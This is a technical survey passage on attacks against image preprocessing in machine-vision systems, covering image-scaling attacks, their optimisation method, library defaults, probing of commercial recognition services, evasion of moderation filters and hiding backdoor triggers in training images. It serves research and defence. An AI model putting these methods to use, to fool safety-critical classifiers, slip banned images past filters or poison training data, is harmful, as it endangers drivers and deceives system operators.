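# Attacks on image preprocessing in machine-vision systems

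## How an image reaches a classifier and where an attacker can intervene

Machine-vision systems are computer systems that interpret photographs and video. Attacks on image preprocessing target the hardware and software that prepare an image for such a system's neural network, rather than the network itself. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from training examples, and a classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to a category, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Before an image reaches the classifier, other components capture it, decode it, convert its colours, resize it and rescale its pixel values. These steps are called preprocessing, and the hardware and software that perform them are called the front end. Much of the front end is non-learned, meaning that programmers or chip designers fixed its behaviour in advance.

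An attacker who controls the front end's output can change the classifier's answer without altering the classifier. Security researchers were slow to study this possibility. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) named only one exception to the general neglect, the image-scaling attacks that Xiao and colleagues had described in 2019, in which a file shows one picture at full size and a different one after downscaling. Automotive research still had the same gap in 2024, when *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues) reviewed 42 security papers relevant to the camera pipeline of self-driving cars and placed only five of them at the stage that contains the image processor and the resizer.

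### From light to an answer

A car's front camera might capture a frame 1928 pixels wide and 1208 high for a classifier that recognises traffic signs. Light passes through the lens and falls on an array of photosensitive elements. These elements measure brightness but cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers place a mosaic of colour filters over them. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a two-by-two block of one red, one blue and two green filters. A readout circuit then turns the measurements into digital values, one row at a time in many sensors. The sensor outputs a raw image of about 2.3 million numbers, each recording one colour at one position.

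The sensor chip itself does some processing, such as correcting defective pixels or reducing noise. The image signal processor (ISP) does most of the rest, turning raw readings into a viewable colour image. It estimates the two missing colours at every pixel of the raw mosaic from the neighbouring pixels, usually reduces the number of bits per value, and adjusts colour and tone. Many ISPs can also crop, resize or compress. The resulting colour image has three numbers per pixel, or about seven million in all.

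A cable connects the camera to the computer. The sending side converts the image into a stream of bits, and the receiving side rebuilds it, ideally with every value intact. In the layout that Kühr and colleagues describe, the ISP is on the receiving side, so the cable carries raw data. Other designs put the ISP inside the camera, so the cable carries the finished colour image.

A live driving system may pass this image straight on. If the image arrives as a file, such as an upload or a stored recording, a decoder turns the compressed bytes into an array of pixel values, typically whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some files hold a fourth value per pixel, the alpha channel, which gives its opacity. Colour and channel conversion then puts the array into the format used to train the network. This step may discard the alpha channel, change the order of red, green and blue, or separate brightness from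 colour. DAVE-2, an experimental NVIDIA system that steers a car using one front camera, separates brightness from colour (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*).

Next, resizing or cropping reduces the full frame from 2.3 million pixels to a smaller array, such as 224×224 (50,176 pixels). Normalisation keeps those dimensions but changes the pixel values, typically by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed measure of spread, which leaves small values centred near zero. In DAVE-2, normalisation is the first layer of the network. Bojarski and colleagues hard-coded it and training does not adjust it, so it functions as preprocessing even though it is part of the network. Finally, the network takes the normalised array and outputs a score for each type of sign in our example, or a steering command in DAVE-2.

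The order of these steps varies between systems, and software at the end of the chain often uses the finished image to set the camera's exposure for later frames.

### The system as f(P(x))

Let *x* be the captured or stored image, *P* all of the preprocessing and *f* the network. The system's output is then *f*(*P*(*x*)). *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) writes the system the same way, but with a different letter for *P*.

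*P* matters to an attacker because it discards information. A common operation crops a 256×256 image to its central 224×224 pixels, discarding 15,360 of 65,536 pixels. Changing those pixels cannot affect the answer. Resizing discards information less visibly. The usual methods are linear, meaning each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, so for one colour channel *P*(*x*) = *Mx*, where *M* is a fixed table of weights. If *P* reduces an image from 1024×1024 to 224×224, finding an input that produces a particular output means solving 50,176 equations in 1,048,576 unknowns. A vast number of inputs satisfy them. Some contain impossible pixel values and many look like noise, but an attacker still has great freedom to choose an *x* that looks innocent to a person and produces the desired *P*(*x*).

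### Adversarial examples, and why a robust network does not help

Most research on deceiving image classifiers concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Given a classifier *f* and an image *x*, an attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate which change to each pixel affects the output most. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. Early methods were mostly white-box, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) attributes the later shift to black-box methods to the fact that attackers would rarely have full access to a model in practice.

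Developers respond by trying to make the network robust. A network is robust around an array *z* if it assigns the same class to every array within distance *ε* of *z*. Even a network that is robust around every natural image can be attacked through *P*. An attacker could submit a file that a person would take for a stop sign but that *P* turns into a clean picture of a speed-limit sign. The network would classify this array as a speed-limit sign, which is correct for the input it received. Its robustness would then help the attacker, because a little noise in the array would not change the classification. Quiring and colleagues make the same point about scaling attacks, which would still work against a network immune to adversarial examples because downscaling can produce a perfect image of whatever class the attacker wants.

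The argument depends on how much of *P*(*x*) the attacker controls. If the attacker can only smear or stripe the image, a more robust network may well handle the damage better.

Attacks on *P* also require different knowledge. A scaling attack requires knowing the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the network, its features or its training data. Common software libraries offer only a handful of resizing methods, so Quiring and colleagues expect an attacker to find the right one in a few attempts. The same file works against any network that receives images from the same resizer. The size limit *ε* is also much less meaningful for these attacks, because if a resizer keeps one pixel in a hundred, an attacker can rewrite those pixels entirely and leave 99 percent of the picture unchanged.

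Attack experiments have often left out preprocessing. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) observes that earlier black-box studies typically assumed no preprocessing, equivalent to setting *P*(*x*) = *x*. Other experiments include resizing but add the adversarial change afterwards. For example, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) resized or cropped the images, applied the attack, then clipped the result to the valid range and normalised it. This is a reasonable way to study a network, but it assumes that the attacker has access to the output of preprocessing. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) regards access to the input of preprocessing as the more realistic assumption.

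Sitawarin and colleagues ran black-box attacks against a standard image classifier, first alone and then with an ordinary preprocessing step *P*, such as resizing, in front of it. For one standard attack, the average change needed to fool the system rose from 3.7 to 28.5 on their measure of distance, where a larger number means a weaker attack. They attribute this to the attack wasting many of its attempts on changes that *P* discarded. When they designed the attack around *P*, it regained its earlier strength. *P* is therefore poor protection against an attacker who studies it.

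### Why resizing is hard to avoid

Designers often can't remove the problem by giving the network the full image, because the structure of many networks fixes the input size. In PilotNet, NVIDIA's successor to DAVE-2, the last image-filtering layer produces 10,240 numbers, and the next layer has trained weights for exactly that many. A larger image would produce more numbers than that layer can take. Some other networks can accept images of several sizes, but developers usually train and use a classifier at one size. Small images also take less storage and computation.

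The standard input sizes are small. VGG19, a widely used classifier, takes 224×224-pixel images, and Inception V3 and V4 take 299×299. Cameras and phones produce much larger images in many different shapes, so nearly every practical system contains a resizer.

DAVE-2 is a useful case because both its camera resolutions and its network's input size are known. The network takes images of 200×66 pixels, while the recommended cameras produced frames from 320×240 to 1928×1208, which have between almost 6 and about 176 times as many pixels. Resizing accounts for only part of the reduction in pixels, because DAVE-2 also crops each frame to a wide strip of the scene below the horizon.

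The equivalent chain in PilotNet is longer. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) first correct the distortion of the particular lens. They then transform the image so that it appears to come from a standard camera position, 1.47 metres above the car's rear axle and 1.77 metres in front of it. Finally, they crop it to a field of view 53 degrees wide, with the horizon at the top edge, and scale the result to 209×65 pixels. This allows one network to serve cars with different cameras in different places. However, the network then depends on four further calculations, and it does not receive the original frame, so it cannot check them.

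### Three threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can change. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) survey threats to vehicle vision from attackers with physical, remote or privileged access. They sort attacks into eight types according to whether they mainly target the system's data, models or inputs. They judge the inputs to be the most exposed, because a printed patch or a lamp is cheap and requires no access to the model. None of the eight types is specific to preprocessing. A crafted file would count as evasion, their term for misleading a model while it is in use. Modified resizing code would come closest to "logic corruption", which they define as altering a model's parameters or structure.

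For attacks on *P* a different division is more useful. The attacker may choose *x*, disturb the camera that records *x*, or replace *P*.

An attacker who supplies an image controls every pixel value in it. Suppose a mapping service accepts drivers' photographs of road signs, classifies them automatically and sends the results to cars. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, 2023) illustrates scaling attacks with two signs that would be dangerous to confuse here, "Do not enter" and "One way". A staff member who opened the file would see one sign, but the classifier would receive the other after scaling.

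Supplying an image to a moving car is harder. Kühr and colleagues rated the risk of the scaling attacks in their review at three out of five, using the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO 21434. Two of these attacks work remotely with standard equipment, but the attacker must already have broken into the car's software to put the image there. Injecting whole frames into the camera cable gives an attacker the same power over *x*. They gave the only such attack in the review the lowest rating because it requires custom hardware, a team of experts and access to within ten centimetres.

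An attacker can interfere with the camera's image capture from outside the car, using light, sound or electromagnetic waves. This gives only partial control over *x* but requires no computer access. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, an attack by Guo and colleagues in which flickering light-emitting diodes exploit the sensor's row-by-row readout. The flicker adds coloured stripes, invisible to people at the roadside, to the recorded image of a traffic sign, and the car's classifier misreads the sign. Kühr and colleagues rated six of 15 sensor attacks as high risk, and for five of those six the attacker can be up to ten metres away.

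Some physical attacks fall outside the scope of this report. Hsiao and colleagues used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier read as 80. The camera recorded the scene faithfully and the preprocessing worked as intended, so the error occurred in the classifier.

An attacker who alters the preprocessing software changes *P* but leaves the scene, the camera and the network as they were. This takes privileged access, for instance through a compromised update. In PilotNet's viewpoint step, an attacker could shift the stored camera position half a metre to one side. Every frame would then show the road as if the car were half a metre from its true position. PilotNet's developers trained the network on deliberately shifted views like these to plan a path back to the centre of the lane, so it would probably respond by steering, and the car would tend to settle about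 half a metre off centre. The danger would depend on the width of the lane and on whether the car had other sensors that could reveal the error.

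## How downscaling can turn one image into another

A scaling attack involves four images. The source image is what a person should see, and the target image is what the network should process. The attacker blends the two into an attack image, the file the system receives. The resizer then turns that file into the output image. If the attack works, the attack image looks like the source and the output image looks like the target.

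*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented an automatic method for building attack images. In one example, a picture that looked like a sheep became a wolf after resizing, and the classifier labelled it "White Wolf". A year later, Quiring and colleagues explained why the attack works against some resizers but not others.

### Resizing as a weighted sum

A resizer handles red, green and blue separately. Common libraries shrink every row first and then every column, so a single row is enough to show how the calculation works.

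Suppose a row of *n* source pixels shrinks to *n′* output pixels. The scaling ratio is β = *n*/*n′*. The resizer moves along the source row in steps of β and stops once for each output pixel. At each stop it multiplies the nearby source pixels by weights and adds up the results. If *s*(*u*) is the value of source pixel *u*, then output pixel *p* is

*d*(*p*) = Σᵤ *w*(*g*(*p*) − *u*) · *s*(*u*)

Here *g*(*p*) is the position of the stop, roughly *p* · β, and *w* is the kernel, a function that weights each source pixel according to its distance from the stop. The weights for each output pixel add up to one. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring source pixels that the resizer combines at each stop.

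The common resizing methods differ mainly in their kernels:

- **Nearest neighbour** copies the source pixel closest to the stop and ignores all the others, so σ is 1.
- **Bilinear** scaling, in its basic form, averages the two pixels on either side of the stop and gives more weight to the closer one, so σ is 2.
- **Bicubic** scaling, in its basic form, uses four pixels and a curved kernel. The two inner pixels get most of the weight, and the two outer ones get small negative weights.
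- **Area** scaling projects the output pixel's footprint onto the source image and averages everything underneath. In TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, each source pixel counts in proportion to how much of it lies inside the footprint. The kernel width equals β, so it grows as the image shrinks further.

In a full image the kernel applies both horizontally and vertically, so basic bilinear scaling combines a 2×2 block of pixels and basic bicubic scaling combines a 4×4 block. Some libraries also offer Lanczos scaling, which resembles bicubic scaling but has a wider kernel.

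For one colour channel of a whole image, the calculation becomes a product of three matrices:

*D* = *L* · *S* · *R*

*S* is the source image with *m* rows and *n* columns, and *D* is the output image with *m′* rows and *n′* columns. *R* has *n* rows and *n′* columns, and each of its columns holds the weights for one column of the output. *L* has *m′* rows and *m* columns, and each of its rows holds the weights for one row of the output. For example, Xiao and colleagues calculated *R* for shrinking a 4×4 image to 2×2 with the bilinear method of Pillow, a popular Python imaging library. Its first column is (3/7, 3/7, 1/7, 0) and its second is (0, 1/7, 3/7, 3/7). The first output pixel in each row is therefore the sum of 3/7 of the first source pixel, 3/7 of the second and 1/7 of the third.

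*L* and *R* depend on the resizing method and the two image sizes, but not on what the picture shows, so an attacker can calculate them once and reuse them for every image of the same size. The attacker does not need to read the library's source code. Xiao and colleagues recovered the weights by resizing a black image with a white diagonal line, which as a matrix is the identity multiplied by 255. Shrinking this image in one direction and dividing the result by 255 gives the weights for that direction, apart from small rounding errors.

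An example in TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* shows the same thing. It shrinks a 5×5 image with ones on the diagonal to three rows: (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67). These rows form the matrix *L* for bilinear scaling from five pixels to three.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker looks for a change Δ to the source image, so that the attack image is *A* = *S* + Δ. In the formulation of Xiao and colleagues, Δ should be as small as possible while still making the resizer produce the target image *T* to within a tolerance ε:

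minimise ‖Δ‖²

subject to ‖*L* · (*S* + Δ) · *R* − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε

and 0 ≤ *S* + Δ ≤ 255 for every pixel.

The first line is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, which measures how far the attack image differs from the source. The second line limits the error at each pixel of the output image. Xiao and colleagues set this limit to 1 percent of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. The third line keeps every pixel at a value an ordinary image file can store.

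Problems of this type, with a squared quantity to minimise and linear constraints, are called quadratic programs. If a solution exists, standard software reliably finds the best one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squares. This sum is an imperfect measure of what people notice. A dark speck in a clear sky and an equally dark speck in grass add the same amount to it, but the speck in the sky is much easier to see.

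The full problem is large. If an 896×896 image shrinks to 224×224, each colour channel has 802,816 unknowns. Xiao and colleagues made the calculation practical by splitting it up and working through the resizer's two steps in reverse:

1. Shrink the source image horizontally only, which gives an intermediate image 224 pixels wide and 896 high.
2. Find the smallest change to this intermediate image that makes it shrink vertically to the target. Vertical shrinking treats each column independently, so this step consists of 224 separate problems with 896 unknowns each.
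3. Use the altered intermediate image as the new target. For each of the 896 rows of the original source image, find the smallest change that makes the row shrink horizontally to the matching row of the altered intermediate image.

This replaces one large problem with 1,120 small ones per colour channel. Xiao and colleagues note that the work of solving a quadratic program grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns. On that basis, splitting the problem reduces the work in this example by a factor of at least about 700. It also makes the result slightly less precise.

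They also described a weaker version of the attack in which the attacker specifies only the target. The computer then searches for an attack image that differs as much as possible from an enlarged copy of the target. The result may look like nothing in particular, which makes it easy to spot, so Quiring and colleagues studied only the version with a chosen source image.

### One row of pixels

A row of eight pixels shows how much the attack depends on the resizer. Each pixel starts at 200, a light grey, and the row will shrink to two pixels, so β is 4. The attacker wants the output pixels to be 40 (dark) and 240 (nearly white), in that order. For each resizer, the table gives the row that produces this output with the smallest sum of squared changes.

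| Resizer | Attack row | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 200, 200, **40**, 200, 200, 200, **240**, 200 | 2 of 8 |
| Bilinear, σ = 2 | 200, **40**, **40**, 200, 200, **240**, **240**, 200 | 4 of 8 |
| Area, σ = 4 | **40**, **40**, **40**, **40**, **240**, **240**, **240**, **240** | 8 of 8 |
| Pillow's bilinear, σ = 8 | No solution | – |

The nearest-neighbour resizer in this example copies the third and seventh pixels, so the attacker can overwrite those two without any optimisation. The bilinear resizer samples halfway between the second and third pixels and weights them equally. The attacker has to change both, because changing only one would require an impossible value of −120 to bring the average down to 40. Against area scaling, the attacker has to change the average of four pixels at a time, and the best solution erases the original row.

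Pillow's bilinear method makes the attack impossible for this row. Its kernel covers up to eight pixels, so the windows for the two output pixels overlap. The weights for the first output pixel are 5, 7, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0, each divided by 28, and the weights for the second are the same numbers in reverse. Darkening the left side enough to bring the first output down to 40 also lowers the second, which cannot rise above about 221 even if the attacker makes the right side as bright as possible.

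### Why so few pixels matter

Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to two properties of a resizer, the step β between its sampling positions and the kernel width σ, which is the number of pixels it combines at each position. If β is larger than σ, the resizer skips some source pixels completely. Even among the pixels it uses, those near the sampling position usually count for much more than those further away. An attacker can therefore concentrate the changes on the few pixels with large weights and leave the rest of the image alone.

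In signal processing, an image is a signal, and shrinking it means sampling that signal at fewer points. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem states that samples can represent a pattern faithfully only if there are at least two per cycle. A resizer that keeps one pixel in four can therefore represent only patterns whose cycles are at least eight pixels long. Finer patterns turn into false, coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. This is why a finely striped shirt can appear to have broad wavy bands in a small photograph.

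The attacker produces aliasing on purpose. A light grey row in which every fourth pixel is dark still looks fairly light from a distance, but if the resizer samples only the dark pixels, the output row is uniformly dark. Anti-aliasing prevents this by smoothing the image before sampling. For example, averaging each dark pixel of value 40 with three neighbours of value 200 gives 160, which is much closer to what a person sees.

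The share of source pixels that can influence the output has a simple upper limit. The output has *m′* · *n′* pixels. Each of them draws on at most σh · σv source pixels, where σh and σv are the horizontal and vertical kernel widths. At most *m′* · *n′* · σh · σv source pixels can therefore matter, out of *m* · *n* in total. Since *n*/*n′* is the horizontal ratio βh and *m*/*m′* is the vertical ratio βv, the share *r* satisfies

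*r* ≤ (σh · σv) / (βh · βv)

If the windows overlap, the calculation counts some pixels more than once and the right-hand side can exceed one, in which case it sets no limit.

Shrinking an 896×896 image to 224×224 reduces each dimension by a factor of 4. Nearest-neighbour scaling uses 50,176 of the 802,816 source pixels, or one in 16. Bilinear scaling with a kernel width of 2 uses at most 200,704, or one in four. Bicubic scaling with a kernel width of 4 may use every pixel.

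The share of pixels that the scaler uses falls quickly as the source image gets larger, because it depends on the product of the width and height ratios. Shrinking a 4032×3024 phone photograph to 224×224 gives ratios of 18 and 13.5. Basic bilinear scaling then uses at most 1.6 percent of the pixels, and nearest neighbour uses 0.4 percent. An attacker who supplies the file usually chooses its size too, and can make the attack harder to see by starting from a larger image.

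The actual share can be much lower than the limit. Quiring and colleagues noticed this in the computer-vision library OpenCV, which places its stops at *g*(*p*) = (*p* + 0.5) · β − 0.5. When β is 4, the stops are at 1.5, 5.5 and so on, halfway between two pixels, but when β is 3, they are at 1, 4, 7 and so on, each on a pixel. The pixel at the stop then gets all the weight, because the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels are zero at every other whole-number distance. All three methods therefore behave like nearest neighbour at any odd whole-number ratio. In the version of TensorFlow they examined, the stops were at *p* · β, and every whole-number ratio had this effect. The weights in TensorFlow's current five-to-three example match OpenCV's formula, which suggests the problem there is now limited to odd ratios.

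An attacker can exploit this by choosing the right image dimensions. If the network takes 224×224 inputs and the system downscales with OpenCV's bilinear method, a 1120×1120 image gives a ratio of exactly 5. Only 4 percent of the image's pixels then affect the result, compared with the general limit of 16 percent.

In the original experiments, Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on three machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, using a sheep image of 672×224 pixels and a wolf image of 224×224. The attack worked against the default resizer in each framework, and against the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods generally. But the horizontal ratio was exactly 3 and the vertical ratio exactly 1, so OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods would have acted as nearest neighbour. The test therefore proved that the attack was possible, but under conditions close to a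 best case for the attacker. Xiao and colleagues did not confirm the attack against area or Lanczos scaling, and they warned against treating a method as safe just because their program had failed to produce an attack image for it.

### What classifiers and people saw

Quiring and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2020. They drew 600 source images at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with a random target image of a different class. The pairs covered scaling ratios from 2 to 10, with 120 pairs in each of five ranges. They used VGG19 as the classifier and took the resizers from OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow 1.13. The main tests covered nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling.

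Their one change to the original attack was to gradually relax the tolerance ε from 1 up to 50 pixel levels if the solver could not find a solution for a row or column. This let an attack proceed when only a small part of the image was hard to solve.

In their first measure, Quiring and colleagues counted an attack as successful if VGG19's five most likely classes for the output image included any of its top five for the target image. This test is fairly lenient, but the results were not borderline. The attack succeeded for every pair with every combination of library and method except Pillow's bilinear scaling, where it succeeded for 87 percent. For the remaining 13 percent, the solver found no suitable attack image, as in the eight-pixel row above.

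The attack must also hide the target image from people, because an attacker who only wanted to fool the classifier could submit the target itself. Quiring and colleagues' second measure was therefore whether people could see the target in the attack image. They recruited 36 people with varied professional backgrounds and showed each person three attack images from every range of ratios. For each image, participants could select one or more of three classes: the source's, the target's and an unrelated one. They counted the attack as hidden only if a participant selected the source class alone.

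With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the attacks when the scaling ratio exceeded 5, though they noticed the target more often at smaller ratios. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted the target, whatever the ratio. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method did not give this protection because it copies single pixels, as the other libraries' versions do.

The kernel widths explain the difference. Quiring and colleagues read them from the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0:

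| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the bilinear and bicubic kernels stay the same size however much the image shrinks, but Pillow enlarges them in proportion to the downscaling ratio. At a ratio of 5, Pillow's bilinear method combines up to 100 pixels (10 in each direction), while OpenCV's combines at most four. An attacker therefore has to alter large areas of the source image when Pillow is used, which makes the target image visible. Pillow's kernels also overlap, so each source pixel contributes to several output pixels, and a change that helps one may spoil its neighbour.

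Larger source images help the attacker under nearest-neighbour scaling but not under area scaling. Suppose the attacker wants to change one output pixel's value by *c*, and the windows do not overlap. The smallest possible sum of squared changes to the source pixels is *c*² divided by the sum of the squared weights. Nearest neighbour has a single weight of 1, so this minimum is *c*². Each output pixel corresponds to β² source pixels, so the average squared change per source pixel is *c*²/β², which shrinks as the source image grows. Area scaling has β² equal weights of 1/β², so the minimum is β² · *c*² and the average is *c*² at every image size.

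Quiring and colleagues also measured visibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses in decibels how closely two images match. They treated more than 25 dB as a strong match and less than 15 dB as a failed attack. If the output pixels must change by 80 levels on average, the formula above gives about 22 dB for nearest neighbour at a ratio of 4 and about 28 dB at a ratio of 8. For area scaling, it gives about 10 dB at every ratio. These rough estimates ignore the limits on pixel values, but they agree with the measured trend for OpenCV and TensorFlow, where PSNR rose with the ratio and passed 25 dB.

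An attack's visibility depends on how the scaling method weights pixels as well as on what share of them it uses. At a ratio of 6, OpenCV's bicubic method uses at most 16 of every 36 pixels, or 44 percent, yet people still missed most attacks in that range. The method gives most of the weight to the inner four pixels of each 4×4 block, so an attacker can make large changes there and only small ones elsewhere.

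The threshold of 5 is only a rough guide. The study was small, and the participants knew what to look for because the target's class was always among the options. Someone glancing through uploaded photographs would probably notice less. The random pairing also worked against the attack, since a real attacker could choose a source image that suits the target, such as one with similar brightness or a busy texture that hides stray pixels. Attacks at ratios below 5 may therefore be harder to notice in practice than in the experiment. However, someone who zooms in on a suspicious file would see the altered pixels as a regular grid of dots, even at high ratios.

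### Default settings today

The library versions in the 2020 study are now old, and some defaults have changed. A scaling attack depends on whether the resizer widens its kernel when shrinking an image, a step known in most libraries as anti-aliasing.

OpenCV has changed the least. According to its *Geometric Image Transformations*, the resize function still uses bilinear interpolation by default and has no anti-aliasing option. OpenCV's developers recommend the area method for shrinking images because it avoids the wavy patterns that aliasing causes. This advice is meant to improve image quality rather than security, but following it also removes the weakness. Anyone who keeps the default is using a method on which people failed to spot attacks at high scaling ratios in 2020.

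Pillow's default scaling method has become harder to attack. In version 6.0, a program that called Pillow directly without naming a method got nearest neighbour, the easiest method to attack. Version 12.2.0 defaults to bicubic scaling, and Pillow's *Concepts* confirms that its bilinear and bicubic resizing use all the source pixels that may contribute to an output pixel.

Two exceptions remain. First, Pillow always uses nearest neighbour for images with one bit per pixel and for palette images, which store each pixel as a reference to a table of colours, even if the developer asks for another method. The attacker chooses the file type, so a program that resizes uploads before converting them to full colour could be vulnerable to a palette image, although the limited number of colours would make the attack image harder to disguise. The second exception is Pillow's general transformation function,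 which can also crop and shrink an image. It uses nearest neighbour by default, and its bilinear method uses only a 2×2 block of pixels and its bicubic method a 4×4 block.

PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, has two common ways to resize an image, and their anti-aliasing defaults are opposites. *Resize*, in the companion image library torchvision, uses bilinear scaling with anti-aliasing on. Before torchvision 0.17, it anti-aliased Pillow images by default but not tensors, PyTorch's own arrays. The same line of code could therefore be safe or exposed, depending on whether the program had already converted the image to a tensor. The lower-level function *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* defaults to nearest neighbour without anti-aliasing. It gives the same result as Pillow when shrinking an image if the developer selects bilinear or bicubic scaling, switches anti-aliasing on and leaves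 the pixel alignment at its default.

TensorFlow's main resize function uses bilinear scaling with anti-aliasing switched off by default. Switching it on stretches the kernel to suit the scaling ratio, much as Pillow does. In Keras, a programming interface closely tied to TensorFlow, *tf.keras.ops.image.resize* also defaults to bilinear scaling without anti-aliasing. The function for loading an image from a file, described in Keras' *Image data loading*, is more exposed still because it uses nearest neighbour when the developer specifies a target size. Otherwise, it leaves the image at full size.

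| Function | Default method | Anti-aliasing by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV resize | Bilinear | No, and no option to add it |
| Pillow resize | Bicubic | Yes, except for one-bit and palette images |
| torchvision Resize | Bilinear | Yes |
| PyTorch interpolate | Nearest neighbour | No |
| TensorFlow image resize | Bilinear | No |
| Keras image resize | Bilinear | No |
| Keras image loading | Nearest neighbour, if given a target size | No |

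Five of these seven functions can still skip source pixels when a developer relies on the defaults. Neither the framework nor the name of the method is enough to determine whether a system is vulnerable. PyTorch appears on both sides of the table, and methods with the same name can work differently. For example, a team might train a classifier with torchvision's bilinear resizing and later rewrite the preprocessing with OpenCV to make it faster. Both methods are called "bilinear", and the classifier might perform about equally well with either on ordinary photographs. But the new version would have a fixed kernel two pixels wide, so a scaling attack that people could easily see before the change might now escape notice.

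## Scaling attacks on training data and deployed services

Researchers testing scaling attacks in a laboratory choose the output size, resizing method and library themselves. Companies that offer image recognition online usually keep these settings private, so an attacker has to infer them from the service's responses.

A small error in the assumed output size can ruin the attack. For example, an attacker might alter every fifth pixel in every fifth row of a 1120×1120 image, expecting a nearest-neighbour resizer to shrink it to 224×224. If the service shrinks it to 227×227 instead, the resizer moves in steps of 4.93 pixels rather than 5. From the ninth output pixel in each row, it starts copying unaltered neighbours, and most of the target image disappears.

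Other preprocessing steps can also interfere with a scaling attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that cropping an image before resizing changes its dimensions, while blurring or recolouring it changes the pixel values the attacker calculated. Rotating it by an arbitrary angle moves the altered pixels away from the resizer's sampling positions. Mirroring may not disrupt the attack, because some resizers treat left and right alike. An attacker who knows about one of these steps can sometimes compensate by applying the reverse operation to the attack image in advance.

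### Probing image-recognition services

Xiao and colleagues found the scaling settings of four commercial services by trial and error. Most popular classifiers take square images with sides of 201 to 300 pixels, and the common frameworks use nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic scaling by default. The search therefore covered 600 combinations of 100 sizes, three methods and two libraries (OpenCV and Pillow).

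Xiao and colleagues tested four combinations of size, scaling method and library with each query. They hid pictures of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in separate regions of a large white image, and each animal would appear only if the service used the combination assigned to it. If the service returned "zebra", it was probably using the zebra's combination. The full search required 150 of these images and took a few minutes at most.

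Each probe is a small scaling attack, so this search can only find vulnerable settings. A service with a safer resizer would probably produce no match. This hardly matters to an attacker, who has no use for settings the attack can't exploit.

The search found a match for all four services, and in each case the library was OpenCV. Xiao and colleagues then built attack images for the inferred settings. Baidu's service labelled a picture of a sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94, and the other three also reported a wolf:

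| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred method | Response to an attack image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227×227 | OpenCV bilinear | "wolf", 0.98 |
| Baidu | 256×256 | OpenCV bicubic | "Grey Wolf", 0.94 |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 0.49 |
| Tencent | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 0.88 |

A larger test reversed the roles and hid a sheep in 935 photographs from 17 unrelated categories. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent each gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every image. Azure returned a list of tags instead of a single class, and the list included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60 percent of the images.

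The test measured how reliably the attack fooled the services, but not whether people could see the sheep. The photographs were 800×600 pixels, so the scaling ratios were only about 2.3 to 3.6. In the 2020 experiment by Quiring and colleagues, participants noticed the target more often at ratios below 5, so many of the 935 images might have looked suspicious to a careful viewer.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest using the attack to get a banned picture past an automatic moderation filter. The source is then the banned picture, and the target is something harmless. Visibility matters less here because a regular grid of stray dots would make the picture uglier but still recognisable to people.

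Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies before publishing in 2019. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions. The table therefore describes the services as they were then.

### Poisoned training images

An attacker can also use scaling against a classifier that is still in training. People may check the training images for tampering or wrong labels, but they normally look at the full-size files, while the network learns from the resized versions. Xiao and colleagues suggested that an attacker could hide wolves in pictures that look like sheep and are labeled "sheep". A reviewer would find nothing wrong, and the network would learn to classify wolves as sheep.

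Corrupting training data in this way is called poisoning. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) combined scaling with two existing poisoning methods to test whether scaling would hide the tampering without weakening the attack.

The first method Quiring and Rieck used, BadNets, creates a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a trained network misbehave. The attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to associate the mark with that class, so it assigns almost any marked image to it but classifies ordinary images as usual. Quiring and Rieck used a black square in the lower left corner as the mark.

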